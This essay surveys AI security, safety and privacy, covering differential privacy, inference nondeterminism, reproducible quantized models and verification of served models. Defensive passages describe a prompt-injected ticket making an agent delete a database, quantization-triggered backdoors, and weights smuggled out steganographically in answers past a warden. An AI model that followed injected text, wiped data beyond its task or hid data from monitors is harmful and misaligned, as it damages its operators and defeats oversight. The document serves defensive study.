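# Requirements for AI systems that are secure, safe and private at once

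## What do security, safety and privacy each ask of an AI system?

People rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort mail, support medical diagnoses, steer cars, and write and run software. Security requires such a system to withstand attackers, safety requires it not to do unacceptable harm, and privacy requires it not to expose the people whose data passes through it. Engineers worked on all of these problems long before machine learning, but in communities that developed largely separately and still use the terms differently.

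Most current AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function whose behaviour is determined by a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the model on one example after another, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. A language model takes in text and produces text. A company usually places standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or running code. Software around the model carries out the commands in its output, so a badly chosen line of text can change files, accounts and databases.

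### Security

Security means protecting a system and its data from anyone who tries to subvert, steal or disable them. Computer security traditionally divides this task into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) explains what each covers for an AI model.

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it. In an AI system, this includes the training data, the weights, the system prompt and the logs of users' conversations. Neural networks often memorise parts of their training data, so an attacker may obtain records without breaking into the server that holds them. In membership inference, the attacker works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. This alone can be damaging. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain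 disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease. Data extraction goes further and recovers long passages of training text word for word. Qi and colleagues cite work that did this to commercial chatbots.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without authority. An attacker might poison the training data or modify the stored weights, but with AI models, manipulating the input is often enough. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the standard countermeasure, trains the model on such examples so that it resists them. Language models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with harmful requests it was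 trained to refuse. Prompt injection is text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. This can happen because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text.

Availability means the service works when authorised people need it. Attackers can disrupt it by flooding a model with requests or by sending "sponge examples", which are inputs designed to use as much energy and time as possible. They can also ruin a model before its release by poisoning enough of its training data.

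A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and do. A model may be secure against a stranger who can only type questions into a web page but not against an employee who can copy the weights. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give a useful checklist: an asset of value, an adversary who wants to do something to it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. Qi and colleagues point out that the company running an AI service can itself be the adversary, since it has access to all the server logs.

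### Safety

Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from a system's behaviour, whether or not anyone intends the harm. The definition is limited to unacceptable harm because every system fails sometimes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) grades failures by severity. A minor failure does about as much harm as correct service would have done good, while the harm from a catastrophic failure is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit, or too great to compare with it. Engineers then set a maximum acceptable probability for each level.

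A model's error rate is not enough to judge its safety, because safety also depends on what the model is used for. A chatbot that gets one answer in a hundred wrong is tolerable for restaurant tips but not for drug doses. A company that moves a model to a new use therefore has to assess its safety again.

### Accident or attack

Security and safety overlap, since an attack on a system often harms people. Lin and colleagues separate them by intent. They define a safe system as one that avoids "unintended harmful outcomes", and a secure system as one that is resilient against "intentional attacks" on its data, algorithms or operations.

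A message that Alice sends to Bob illustrates the difference between safety and security. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes it and notices if the two numbers disagree. Eve, who wants to change the message on purpose, can easily defeat this check by altering the text and computing a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's change, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Noise and Eve could produce the same corrupted message, but the checksum only detects the change made by noise. Testing a system only against noise therefore reveals very little about how it will fare against an opponent.

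Qi and colleagues describe three differences between safety and security besides intent. The first is the direction of harm, since safety concerns what a system does to its surroundings and security concerns what outsiders do to the system. The second is governance. In aviation, one set of rules covers maintenance and flying procedures and another covers passenger screening and cockpit doors, each with its own experts. Liability may also differ. Qi and colleagues suggest that under US law, a company that built no guardrails could be liable for harm from its model, while a company that followed best practice might escape liability if users broke through the guardrails.

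The remaining dimension is how each field frames its problems, and here the difference is mathematical. Let θ stand for the weights, x for an input, y for the right answer and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. Work on accidents mostly aims for a low average loss over the inputs that occur in normal use:

min over θ of E[ L(θ; x, y) ]

An attacker does not pick inputs at random. Security therefore looks for weights that do well even when somebody makes the worst change r that the threat model allows:

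min over θ of E[ max over r of L(θ; x + r, y) ]

Adversarial training tries to solve this second problem by searching for a bad r at each step and then adjusting the weights on the altered input. Robustness means behaving correctly when inputs or conditions change, and it is called "adversarial robustness" when an attacker chooses the change. The two formulas can give very different results for the same model. A fault triggered by accident once in a million uses barely changes the average, but, as Qi and colleagues note, an attacker who controls the conditions that trigger it can cause it every time.

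### Three hard cases

An agent with permission to edit a company's customer database might be told to remove duplicate entries and delete the whole table instead. Lin and colleagues would call this a safety failure because nobody attacked anything. It is also a safety failure under Qi and colleagues' scheme, because the company suffers the harm, there is no adversary, and it is most useful to know how often agents make this mistake.

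Now suppose that the agent reads a support ticket in which a stranger has written that the table is obsolete and must go, and the agent deletes it. The company's loss is the same as before. Lin and colleagues treat a successful prompt injection as a security breach that leads to a safety failure. That seems right, but it fits poorly with their own definition of safety, which covers unintended harm, because the stranger intended this harm. The harm could still count as unintended because neither the builder nor the user intended it, but then so does the harm from almost every successful attack, and intent no longer separates security from safety. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by describing a causal chain that begins with a security failure and ends in damage that falls within the scope of safety.

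Another problem with the intent-based view is that it classifies the same weakness differently depending on whether there is an attacker. If the ticket had come from an honest customer who pasted in a maintenance script that happened to contain a delete command, the agent would still have carried out the command. The event would then count as a safety failure, although the weakness and the repair are the same. Qi and colleagues concede that there is a grey area between accident and attack, and place in it people who feed hostile inputs to a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

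In the last case, a user with an ordinary account asks a model in plain words for help with a crime, and the model, which is working properly, helps. Lin and colleagues' definitions don't clearly cover this. The user intends the harm, so it is not an unintended outcome, and a polite request is hardly an attack on the system's data, algorithms or operations. Their summary of chatbot risks lists avoiding harmful instructions under safety and preventing intentional misuse under security.

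Qi and colleagues treat malicious use first as a safety problem because they start from the harm. Developers respond by training models to refuse, and a user who rewrites a refused request as a jailbreak is attacking the integrity of that guardrail. A flaw in the guardrail matters because developers may later rely on the same kind of guardrail in a more capable model. Critics sometimes dismiss jailbreaks on the ground that a chatbot's bomb-making instructions are too naive to be of use, which may be a fair point about safety today but leaves the flaw in place.

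The cases are easier to sort if one asks separately whether somebody subverted the system and whether its behaviour caused unacceptable harm. The accidental deletion involved harm without subversion, and the injected ticket involved both. The plain request for criminal help involves only harm, until the user resorts to a jailbreak. A thief who copies the weights and never runs them has breached security but has not yet hurt anybody. Intent is still a good basis for choosing a system's tests and defences, but it is a poor way to decide who should worry about the harm.

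Using these terms loosely also causes practical problems. If researchers call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include security without saying so, officials who read the term narrowly may leave security out. Qi and colleagues searched one of Meta's technical reports on its Llama language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on the model. Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both.

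### One system with several attributes

Computer engineers had faced much the same muddle decades earlier. A joint committee began work on a common vocabulary in 1980, and the 2004 taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues grew out of that effort. Its central term is dependability, the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted", and its main attributes all describe one and the same system:

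- availability: readiness for correct service
- reliability: continuity of correct service
- safety: absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity: absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability: ability to undergo changes and repairs

Security adds confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure, to integrity and availability. A specification states how often and how badly the system may fail on each attribute, and under which kinds of fault. One design may not be able to do well on all of them, and the taxonomy mentions conflicts, for example between availability and safety.

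In the taxonomy, a fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure occurs when the error reaches the service that users receive. A vulnerability is an internal fault that allows an external fault to do damage. In the database story, the vulnerability might be that the agent had permission to delete whole tables when it only needed to delete rows. The stranger's malicious ticket and the honest customer's script are both external faults that do their damage through that permission, so the company could stop both by withdrawing it. Avižienis and colleagues saw the same similarity between an intruder and a burst of radiation that gets into hardware where shielding is missing.

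Malice and intent are two of the eight criteria by which the taxonomy sorts faults. Because they are separate, a fault can be deliberate without being malicious, as when an operator knowingly breaks a procedure without seeing the danger. Another example is the developer's decision to give the agent sweeping permissions for convenience, which was neither an accident nor an attack. The taxonomy also defines integrity more broadly. Its definition covers any improper alteration, including the authorised agent's mistaken deletion of the table, which a definition limited to unauthorised change would miss.

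The older vocabulary depends on people being able to tell correct service from incorrect service, at least after the event, but nobody has a full specification of the correct answers for a general-purpose chatbot. It also has no separate attribute for privacy. The closest is confidentiality, which covers only unauthorised disclosures.

### Privacy

Privacy means appropriate limits on what others can learn about people from data, a model or its outputs. An organisation can obey every access rule and still reveal private information about people through what it releases on purpose. In 1997 the researcher Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by matching a database without names against public voter registrations by gender, zip code and date of birth. A December 2023 draft guide from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,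 describes the case and her finding that those three details uniquely identify 87% of the US population. A trained model is also a kind of release, and membership inference is one way to learn about individuals from it.

Differential privacy is a mathematical bound on how much one person's record can change what comes out. Let M be an algorithm that makes some random choices, let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and let O be any set of possible outputs. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and O,

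Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The probabilities come from the algorithm's random choices. D and D′ are interchangeable, so the bound holds in both directions. This means that the chance of any outcome is about the same whether or not a given person contributes their data. In its announcement of the finished guide, NIST (2025) describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset.

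An old survey technique shows how randomness can achieve this. A respondent who is asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question first flips a coin. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A person with the embarrassing trait therefore says yes with probability 3/4, and a person without it says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, which is about e^1.1, so the technique has an ε of about 1.1 and a δ of zero. A single yes doesn't prove that the respondent has the trait, but the researcher can still estimate how common the trait is in the group. If a share p has it, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 40% of respondents say yes, the researcher can estimate that about 30% have the trait.

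How much protection a guarantee gives depends heavily on ε. Take δ as zero, and take an outcome that has one chance in a thousand without your record:

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest factor by which your record can multiply a probability (e^ε) | about 1.105 | about 148 |
| Highest chance of the outcome with your record | 1.1 in 1,000 | 148 in 1,000 |
| Certainty an observer can reach that your record is in the data, starting from 50% | 52.5% | 99.3% |

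Both columns count as differential privacy. An algorithm may leak less than its bound allows, but a ceiling of 99.3% guarantees very little privacy.

The term δ allows for a small probability that the ε bound does not hold, and it must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. With a δ of one in a million, for example, an algorithm could publish the complete record of one person picked at random from a million and still satisfy the definition.

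Privacy losses also add up across releases. By the simplest accounting, fifty releases from the same data at ε = 0.1 each total ε = 5, which moves everyone from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. Since the bound covers one record, a person with ten records in the data has a bound of ten times ε.

Differential privacy does not stop people from using a study's general findings to draw conclusions about individuals. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise its estimate of a smoker's risk even if that smoker never took part. The definition permits this because the study would have reached much the same result whether or not he took part. Differential privacy also does not protect the raw data in storage. NIST warns that a breach that leaks the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee, so differential privacy depends on ordinary security.

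### Four supporting properties

Reproducibility means getting the same result again from the same inputs, where "the same result" can mean identical bytes, the same distribution or the same conclusion, depending on the claim. It serves safety and security because it helps engineers trace failures and notice when somebody has tampered with a model. Interpretability is how well people can find out why a model produced an output. It mainly serves safety, since people may discover a bad reason before it does damage. Verifiability is how well someone who does not trust the builder can check a claim about the system. It can serve security, safety or privacy, depending on the claim. Reliability means performing the intended task consistently and predictably under ordinary variation and accidental faults. It mainly serves safety and does much less for security, because attackers look for conditions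 that rarely occur in ordinary use.

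## Why does the same AI system give different results, and when does that matter?

Suppose the company whose agent deleted the customer table wants to find out what went wrong. Its engineers give the agent the same support ticket again, and this time it doesn't delete the table. Somebody may have changed the model since the first run, or the model's output may simply vary from run to run. The engineers can't tell which from a single rerun.

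The strictest of the three kinds of reproducibility is identical bytes, which means two outputs or files match in every bit. The same distribution means individual outputs may differ, but each possible output keeps the same probability. The same conclusion means the numbers may change slightly, but the finding stays the same.

Forensics, the reconstruction of an incident, needs identical bytes. An investigator might remove only the stranger's sentence from the ticket to see whether the agent still deletes the table. If the agent behaves differently between two runs on the same input, she can't tell whether removing the sentence caused the change. Some training needs identical bytes too. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and learns from their scores. Often one program generates the answers while another updates the weights. According to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*,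 a small model earned lower rewards over 100 steps when the two programs' arithmetic differed slightly than when it matched bit for bit.

A safety audit mostly needs the distribution of a model's outputs. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor who looks at one deterministic run can miss rare but dangerous outputs. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, an auditor needs about 3,000 independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An auditor checking whether a company is running the approved version needs to compare bytes instead.

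For most research, it is enough that repeated runs lead to the same conclusion. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), which tests a way to make models write safer code, reran one of its tests five times on the model's least random setting. The share of secure programs barely changed, and the paper calls the remaining variation negligible. Five runs of one model in one scenario are thin evidence, but rerunning the test is the right way to check that claim.

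Privacy law adds a case in which the model should change but the procedure for training it has to stay the same. *Secure code development for AI Systems*, a teaching text on a European Union site, says developers should be able to retrain a model after someone asks for their data to be removed. The retraining has to use the same code, settings and version of every software library. Developers usually package these in a container, a bundle that runs the same way on different machines.

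An auditor can sample many outputs from an AI system and still replay any of them exactly. Software draws its "random" numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so she can run the system with 3,000 different seeds, record each one, and replay the run that went wrong. This only works if everything else in the computation repeats exactly, and on most servers it doesn't.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

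A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores, and at temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Commercial services still give different answers to the same prompt at this setting, even though the choice of token is no longer random.

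The trouble starts with addition. Computers keep only a limited number of binary digits, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. In the common 64-bit format, the position of the brackets changes the answer:

- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 becomes 0.30000000000000004 + 0.3, which gives 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) becomes 0.1 + 0.5, which gives 0.6

In the first sum, the stored values of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to a value exactly halfway between two numbers the format can hold. The rule for ties rounds it up, and adding 0.3 produces another tie that also rounds up. In the second sum, the stored 0.2 is slightly too large and the stored 0.3 is too small by the same amount, so the errors cancel.

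The two answers differ by about one part in five quadrillion. But language models usually compute in 16-bit formats, which are much less precise, and they add up thousands of products for each score.

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) rejects the popular explanation that a server changes the order of its additions because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at different times and results are added as they arrive. The computations by which a language model produces text normally don't depend on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives the same bits every time.

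The cause is the number of other people using the service. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum into pieces, gives each piece to a different core and adds the subtotals at the end. This changes how the numbers are grouped, and therefore how they are rounded. If a user sends the same prompt at noon and at midnight, when the load is different, the last digits of the scores can differ.

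A tiny change usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied for the top score, it can swap them, and the model then continues from a different text. He sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero from a large open model, Qwen3-235B, each 1,000 tokens long. He got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

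*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, by comparing answers generated one at a time with answers generated under normal load. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they hardly ever matched again.

He rewrote the kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for each operation, so that they add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Engineers call such kernels batch-invariant. With them, all 1,000 answers came out identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. He had put little work into optimising the kernels, so these times reflect the state of a prototype more than the slowdown that determinism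 requires.

### What serving software offers in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models, now both have a deterministic mode built on this idea. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested how far the promise holds. They ran the same text through each program in different ways and counted how often the complete list of next-token scores matched in every bit. Their "batch" test varied the size and order of the batch. Their "reading and writing" test compared the scores a model computes while generating a text with those it computes when it reads the same text in one go. These are the results with one widely used set of attention kernels, FlashAttention 3:

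| Mode | Llama3.1-8B, batch | Llama3.1-8B, reading and writing | Gemma3-4B, batch | Gemma3-4B, reading and writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, default | 156 of 296 | 59 of 384 | 81 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |

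So the modes work on one model and fail on another. Even on Llama, SGLang's deterministic mode matched only 3 of 384 pairs in the reading-and-writing test after a switch to a different set of kernels. Besides varying the batch size, a busy server cuts long prompts into chunks and reuses stored work from earlier requests, and each of these can change the order of additions. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, and Qin and colleagues don't call every mismatch a bug. Still, an investigator should test a "deterministic" mode on her own model before relying on it.

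Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, Vosti, with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and stored work cannot alter the scores. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either program's default. As they note, a program that consistently computes the wrong scores still meets their definition of determinism.

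Making one request deterministic can also slow down the other requests in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of them needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and speed fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels, then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size, where the order of additions never changes. It keeps the tokens that agree and redoes the rest. When 2% of requests needed determinism, the median response time rose from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds.

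LLM-42 suits a company that replays an occasional incident, but not a laboratory that needs every answer to be exactly reproducible. *CoRun* (2026), which describes a rival method that pads batches with dummy entries, reports that LLM-42 performs worse than both *CoRun* and ordinary batch-invariant kernels when all requests need determinism.

None of this carries over automatically to other hardware. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list the GPU type, the number of GPUs sharing the work and the choice of kernels among the causes of variation. A log meant to support exact replay therefore has to record the machine as well as the prompt, seed and model. An agent's results also vary when its tools return something new.

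### Reproducible builds and signed models

Everything so far assumed that the engineers know which model file they are running. Engineers have a well-developed way to check this for ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, and a compiler translates it into the binary file that computers run. A publisher can compute a hash of the binary, which is a short fingerprint of its bytes, and sign the hash with a secret key. The signature proves who released the file, but a publisher who secretly added a back door can still produce a valid signature for that file.

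With a reproducible build, anybody can compile the source again and compare the result with the original binary. If the bytes match, the binary came from that source. To make builds reproducible, programmers had to remove many accidental differences, such as time stamps, folder names and the order in which a computer lists its files. Where a difference still affected the output, they recorded the build environment so that others could recreate it. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, now pass this test.

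AI developers have begun to adopt the signing half. NVIDIA, for instance, signs the models in its own catalogue. But people who run a model on their own computer rarely use the file the developer signed. They download a quantized copy, usually made by someone else.

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. The quantizer divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a small whole number called a code. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes the code 2, which the model later reads as 0.2. A code often takes 4 bits, while the original weight took 16. The quantizer searches for the scale that distorts the block least. It may also use a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text.

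Floating-point arithmetic matters again in the search for scales. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once, while others keep two steps and round twice. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can determine which one is chosen, and a different scale changes the codes in its block. Liu and Tsai quantized one model on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with a different kind of processor. Three of the four formats they tried had different bytes on the two machines. With merging turned off on both, all four matched. Turning it off made no measurable difference to the quality of the one model on which they tested this.

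### The audit of 198 repositories

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the hosting site Hugging Face for models in GGUF, a popular file format for quantized models. For the 198 that contained a model file, they checked whether an outsider could find everything needed to rebuild a representative file: the original weights, the quantizer version, any calibration file used, and the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings).

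The answer was no for all 198. No file could have passed on its metadata, because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so Liu and Tsai also searched the repositories' descriptions. Nineteen named the version of the quantizer, but none gave the full environment. The original weights and any calibration file were easier to find, and by a generous count both were available for 148 repositories.

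Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild some files anyway. They picked four repositories from one unusually open publisher and took two files from each, one at roughly 4 bits per weight and one at 8. Using only what the descriptions disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight files. Two settings were missing: whether the compiler had merged multiplications and additions, and the publisher's recipe, which keeps certain parts of the model at higher precision than the file's label suggests. After they supplied both, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor.

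On the Apple machine, 5 of the 8 files matched. Two of the additional failures occurred because the two processors write blocks of zeros differently, although the values are equal. The file that failed on every machine came from an older version of the quantizer, which adapts itself to the machine that compiles it. None of the six configurations tested produced the right bytes for that file.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. The typical difference was about five parts in 100,000, enough to change 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of data) when they quantized with it. So a publisher has to release the calibration file itself, not just a description of how it was made.

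I would read the study as good news about the technology and bad news about the paperwork.

For recent files, the gap comes down to a few settings that a publisher could write down in a minute, although these four repositories disclosed more than most. Liu and Tsai want whoever quantizes a model to sign a list of all the inputs, so that others can independently repeat the work and publish whether they got the same bytes.

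### What exact rebuilding cannot detect

A matching rebuild proves that the model was quantized honestly from the stated inputs, but not that those inputs are safe. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantizes them. Anyone who honestly rebuilds such a model will get exactly the published bytes, including the back door. A rebuild would also reproduce the effects of a maliciously chosen calibration file.

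Without an exact match, a checker has to judge whether the differences come from tampering, which is a much weaker test. Liu and Tsai measured how much untampered rebuilds differ from each other, then hid changes within that normal variation. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make about two million small, evenly scattered edits without standing out. A targeted attack needed far less change. By slightly altering the numbers that represent a single token, they got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and all three of their statistical tests missed it. An exact comparison would have caught either attack, since one altered bit changes the hash.

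### Does determinism help the attacker?

Consistent responses also help attackers. If a model always responds to the same input in the same way, attackers can test attacks on their own copy until one works and expect it to work on the real target. Random variation would at least make them unsure that it will.

There is some evidence that variation hinders attacks. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) describes an attack that improves a prompt by comparing token probabilities. It reports that a hosted OpenAI model returned different probabilities for identical requests, which caused problems for the search. But nobody seems to have measured whether deterministic serving raises the success rate of attacks, so the objection that it helps attackers is based mostly on argument.

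Accidental variation looks like a weak defence because an attacker can retry. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Rounding differences also don't provide much variation, given that He's 1,000 answers all had the same first 102 tokens. Determinism guarantees the same output only when the complete input is the same, so an attacker who doesn't know the system prompt or the rest of the conversation still cannot rehearse the exact case.

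The objection is strongest when the attacker gets only one attempt, as with a malicious email that an agent will read once. If he knows the whole setup, determinism lets him work out beforehand whether the email will succeed. But it also lets the defender replay the email afterwards, find what triggered the failure and check that the repair stops it. For a company that expects further attacks, this benefit seems to outweigh the attacker's advantage.

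When the randomness is deliberate, the company can keep most of the benefit of repeatable runs without sharing it with attackers, because replaying a run requires the seed, which the company need not publish. The random number generator must also be hard to predict. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026) describes how an attacker who has already planted code in the serving software can work out the state of a common generator from its past outputs and then steer the model's choice of tokens. A cryptographic generator with a secret, logged seed would let investigators repeat a run that outsiders cannot predict, provided that the company guards the log as carefully as its keys.

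## How can an outsider check which model produced an output?

A customer usually has only the prompt she sent and the text that came back, whereas an engineer replaying an incident inside the company has the weights, the logs and the random seed. If a hospital pays for a particular model because a regulator has tested it on patient records, neither the hospital nor the regulator can tell from one summary whether that model wrote it. The provider also has good reasons not to hand over its weights or other customers' prompts.

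The provider may also have a reason to cheat. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions that would save the provider money, such as a smaller model at busy times, a more heavily quantized copy, a shortened conversation history, less hidden reasoning, or a stored answer to a similar question. A customer can't detect occasional substitutions from the text.

Honest providers also make mistakes. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) mention in *DiFR* that some companies' deployments of the open model Kimi K2 were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on a rough measure of tool calling. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from picking the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

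A provider could sign each answer, which would show that nobody altered the text on its way to the customer. But the customer would still have to trust the provider about which model wrote it.

### Re-running the computation

The most direct check is to rerun the model. The provider records the prompt, settings, seed and output, and a checker with a trusted copy of the model feeds in the prompt and output together. The model computes its next-token scores at every position in a single pass, so the checker doesn't have to regenerate the text one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues say that such a pass often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

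If both sides use the same hardware and the same batch-invariant software, the checker can require an exact match. Otherwise, rounding differences occasionally cause mismatches even when both sides run the same model, and the checker has to decide whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from a different model.

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", makes this decision with the help of a shared seed. Its main version works with the way vLLM picks tokens. The software adds random noise to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total. If token i has score ℓᵢ and noise gᵢ, and the temperature is T, the total is

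zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

A checker who knows the seed can reproduce the noise. The divergence of the provider's token is the gap between the highest total and that token's total:

divergence = (largest zᵢ) − z(provider's token)

Suppose a summary could continue with "mild" or "severe". At temperature 1, the checker's copy gives "mild" a score of 2.0 and "severe" a score of 1.5. The noise is 0.1 for "mild" and 0.9 for "severe", so the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and the checker expects "severe". If the provider's text has "severe", the divergence is 0. If it has "mild", the divergence is 0.3. If the totals were 2.400 and 2.399, rounding could easily swap the two words, but the divergence would be only 0.001. Without the seed, the checker would learn very little from this token, because the model picks "mild" about 62% of the time and "severe" about 38%, so either word would look normal.

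One token is rarely enough to show which model produced an output, so the checker caps extreme values, averages the divergence over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from runs known to be honest.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, the largest with 30 billion weights. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens each. Some runs followed the promised settings but used different GPUs or software. Others each contained one deliberate error: weights quantized to 4 bits, stored intermediate results reduced to 8 bits, a temperature of 1.1 instead of the promised 1.0, or the wrong seed.

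Karvonen and colleagues measured success by AUC, the "area under the curve". Lowering the threshold for flagging a batch catches more cheating but also flags more honest batches. The curve plots the share of dishonest batches caught against the share of honest batches flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They report AUC at a false positive rate of 1%, which concentrates on thresholds that flag no more than one honest batch in 100.

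DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens (a few paragraphs of text), without requiring extra computation from the provider. Even with an AUC this high, a flagged provider may be honest. A checker who tests 10,000 honest batches at a 1% false positive rate will flag about 100 of them, so it makes sense to test a flagged provider again before accusing it.

The figure of 300 tokens also comes from favourable conditions. When the honest runs of the 30-billion-parameter model came from two types of GPU, the checker needed a few thousand tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, and the standard score couldn't reliably detect the change in temperature. Detecting small changes takes many tokens because a slightly altered model still picks the expected token more than 95% of the time.

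The shared seed makes the check hard to fool. A simpler detector measures only how probable the provider's tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until the average matched the expected value, but DiFR still detected the substitution.

They also built a faster variant that compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values. It needed no shared seed and detected 4-bit quantization from only two tokens. But the fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could write any text it liked, run the right model over it afterwards and send matching fingerprints.

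DiFR requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. For open models, customers can already run spot checks at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. A dishonest provider could evade these checks by serving the proper model only to requests at temperature zero.

### Catching weights hidden in ordinary answers

A provider can also use re-execution to protect itself. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has taken over a model's server and wants to steal the weights. The server has to send out large amounts of text anyway, so the attacker could hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers. Hiding a message in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

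Rinberg and colleagues describe the problem as a game. The attacker receives a random string, which represents the weights, and must encode it in a response. A warden, who knows the seed, either flags the response or lets it through. The attacker wins if an outside partner can recover the whole string from a response that got through. A good warden keeps the attacker's chance of winning close to that of a blind guess and seldom flags honest responses.

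Re-execution helps the warden because the seed leaves the attacker little choice of tokens. A position carries no hidden information if the warden would accept only one token there, and at most one bit if the warden would accept two.

The tests covered open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest model, the check cut the amount of data an undetected attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. If a service sends out about a terabyte of data each day, stealing a one-terabyte model's weights would take over 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues give the false positive rate as below 1% in their abstract and as 0.01% in their list of contributions, a hundredfold difference that would matter a great deal to the people reviewing the alarms.

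The result depends on a secure log of every prompt, output and seed, and on a verification server that the attacker can't reach. It also assumes that the attacker has no other way to get data out, such as carrying off a disk.

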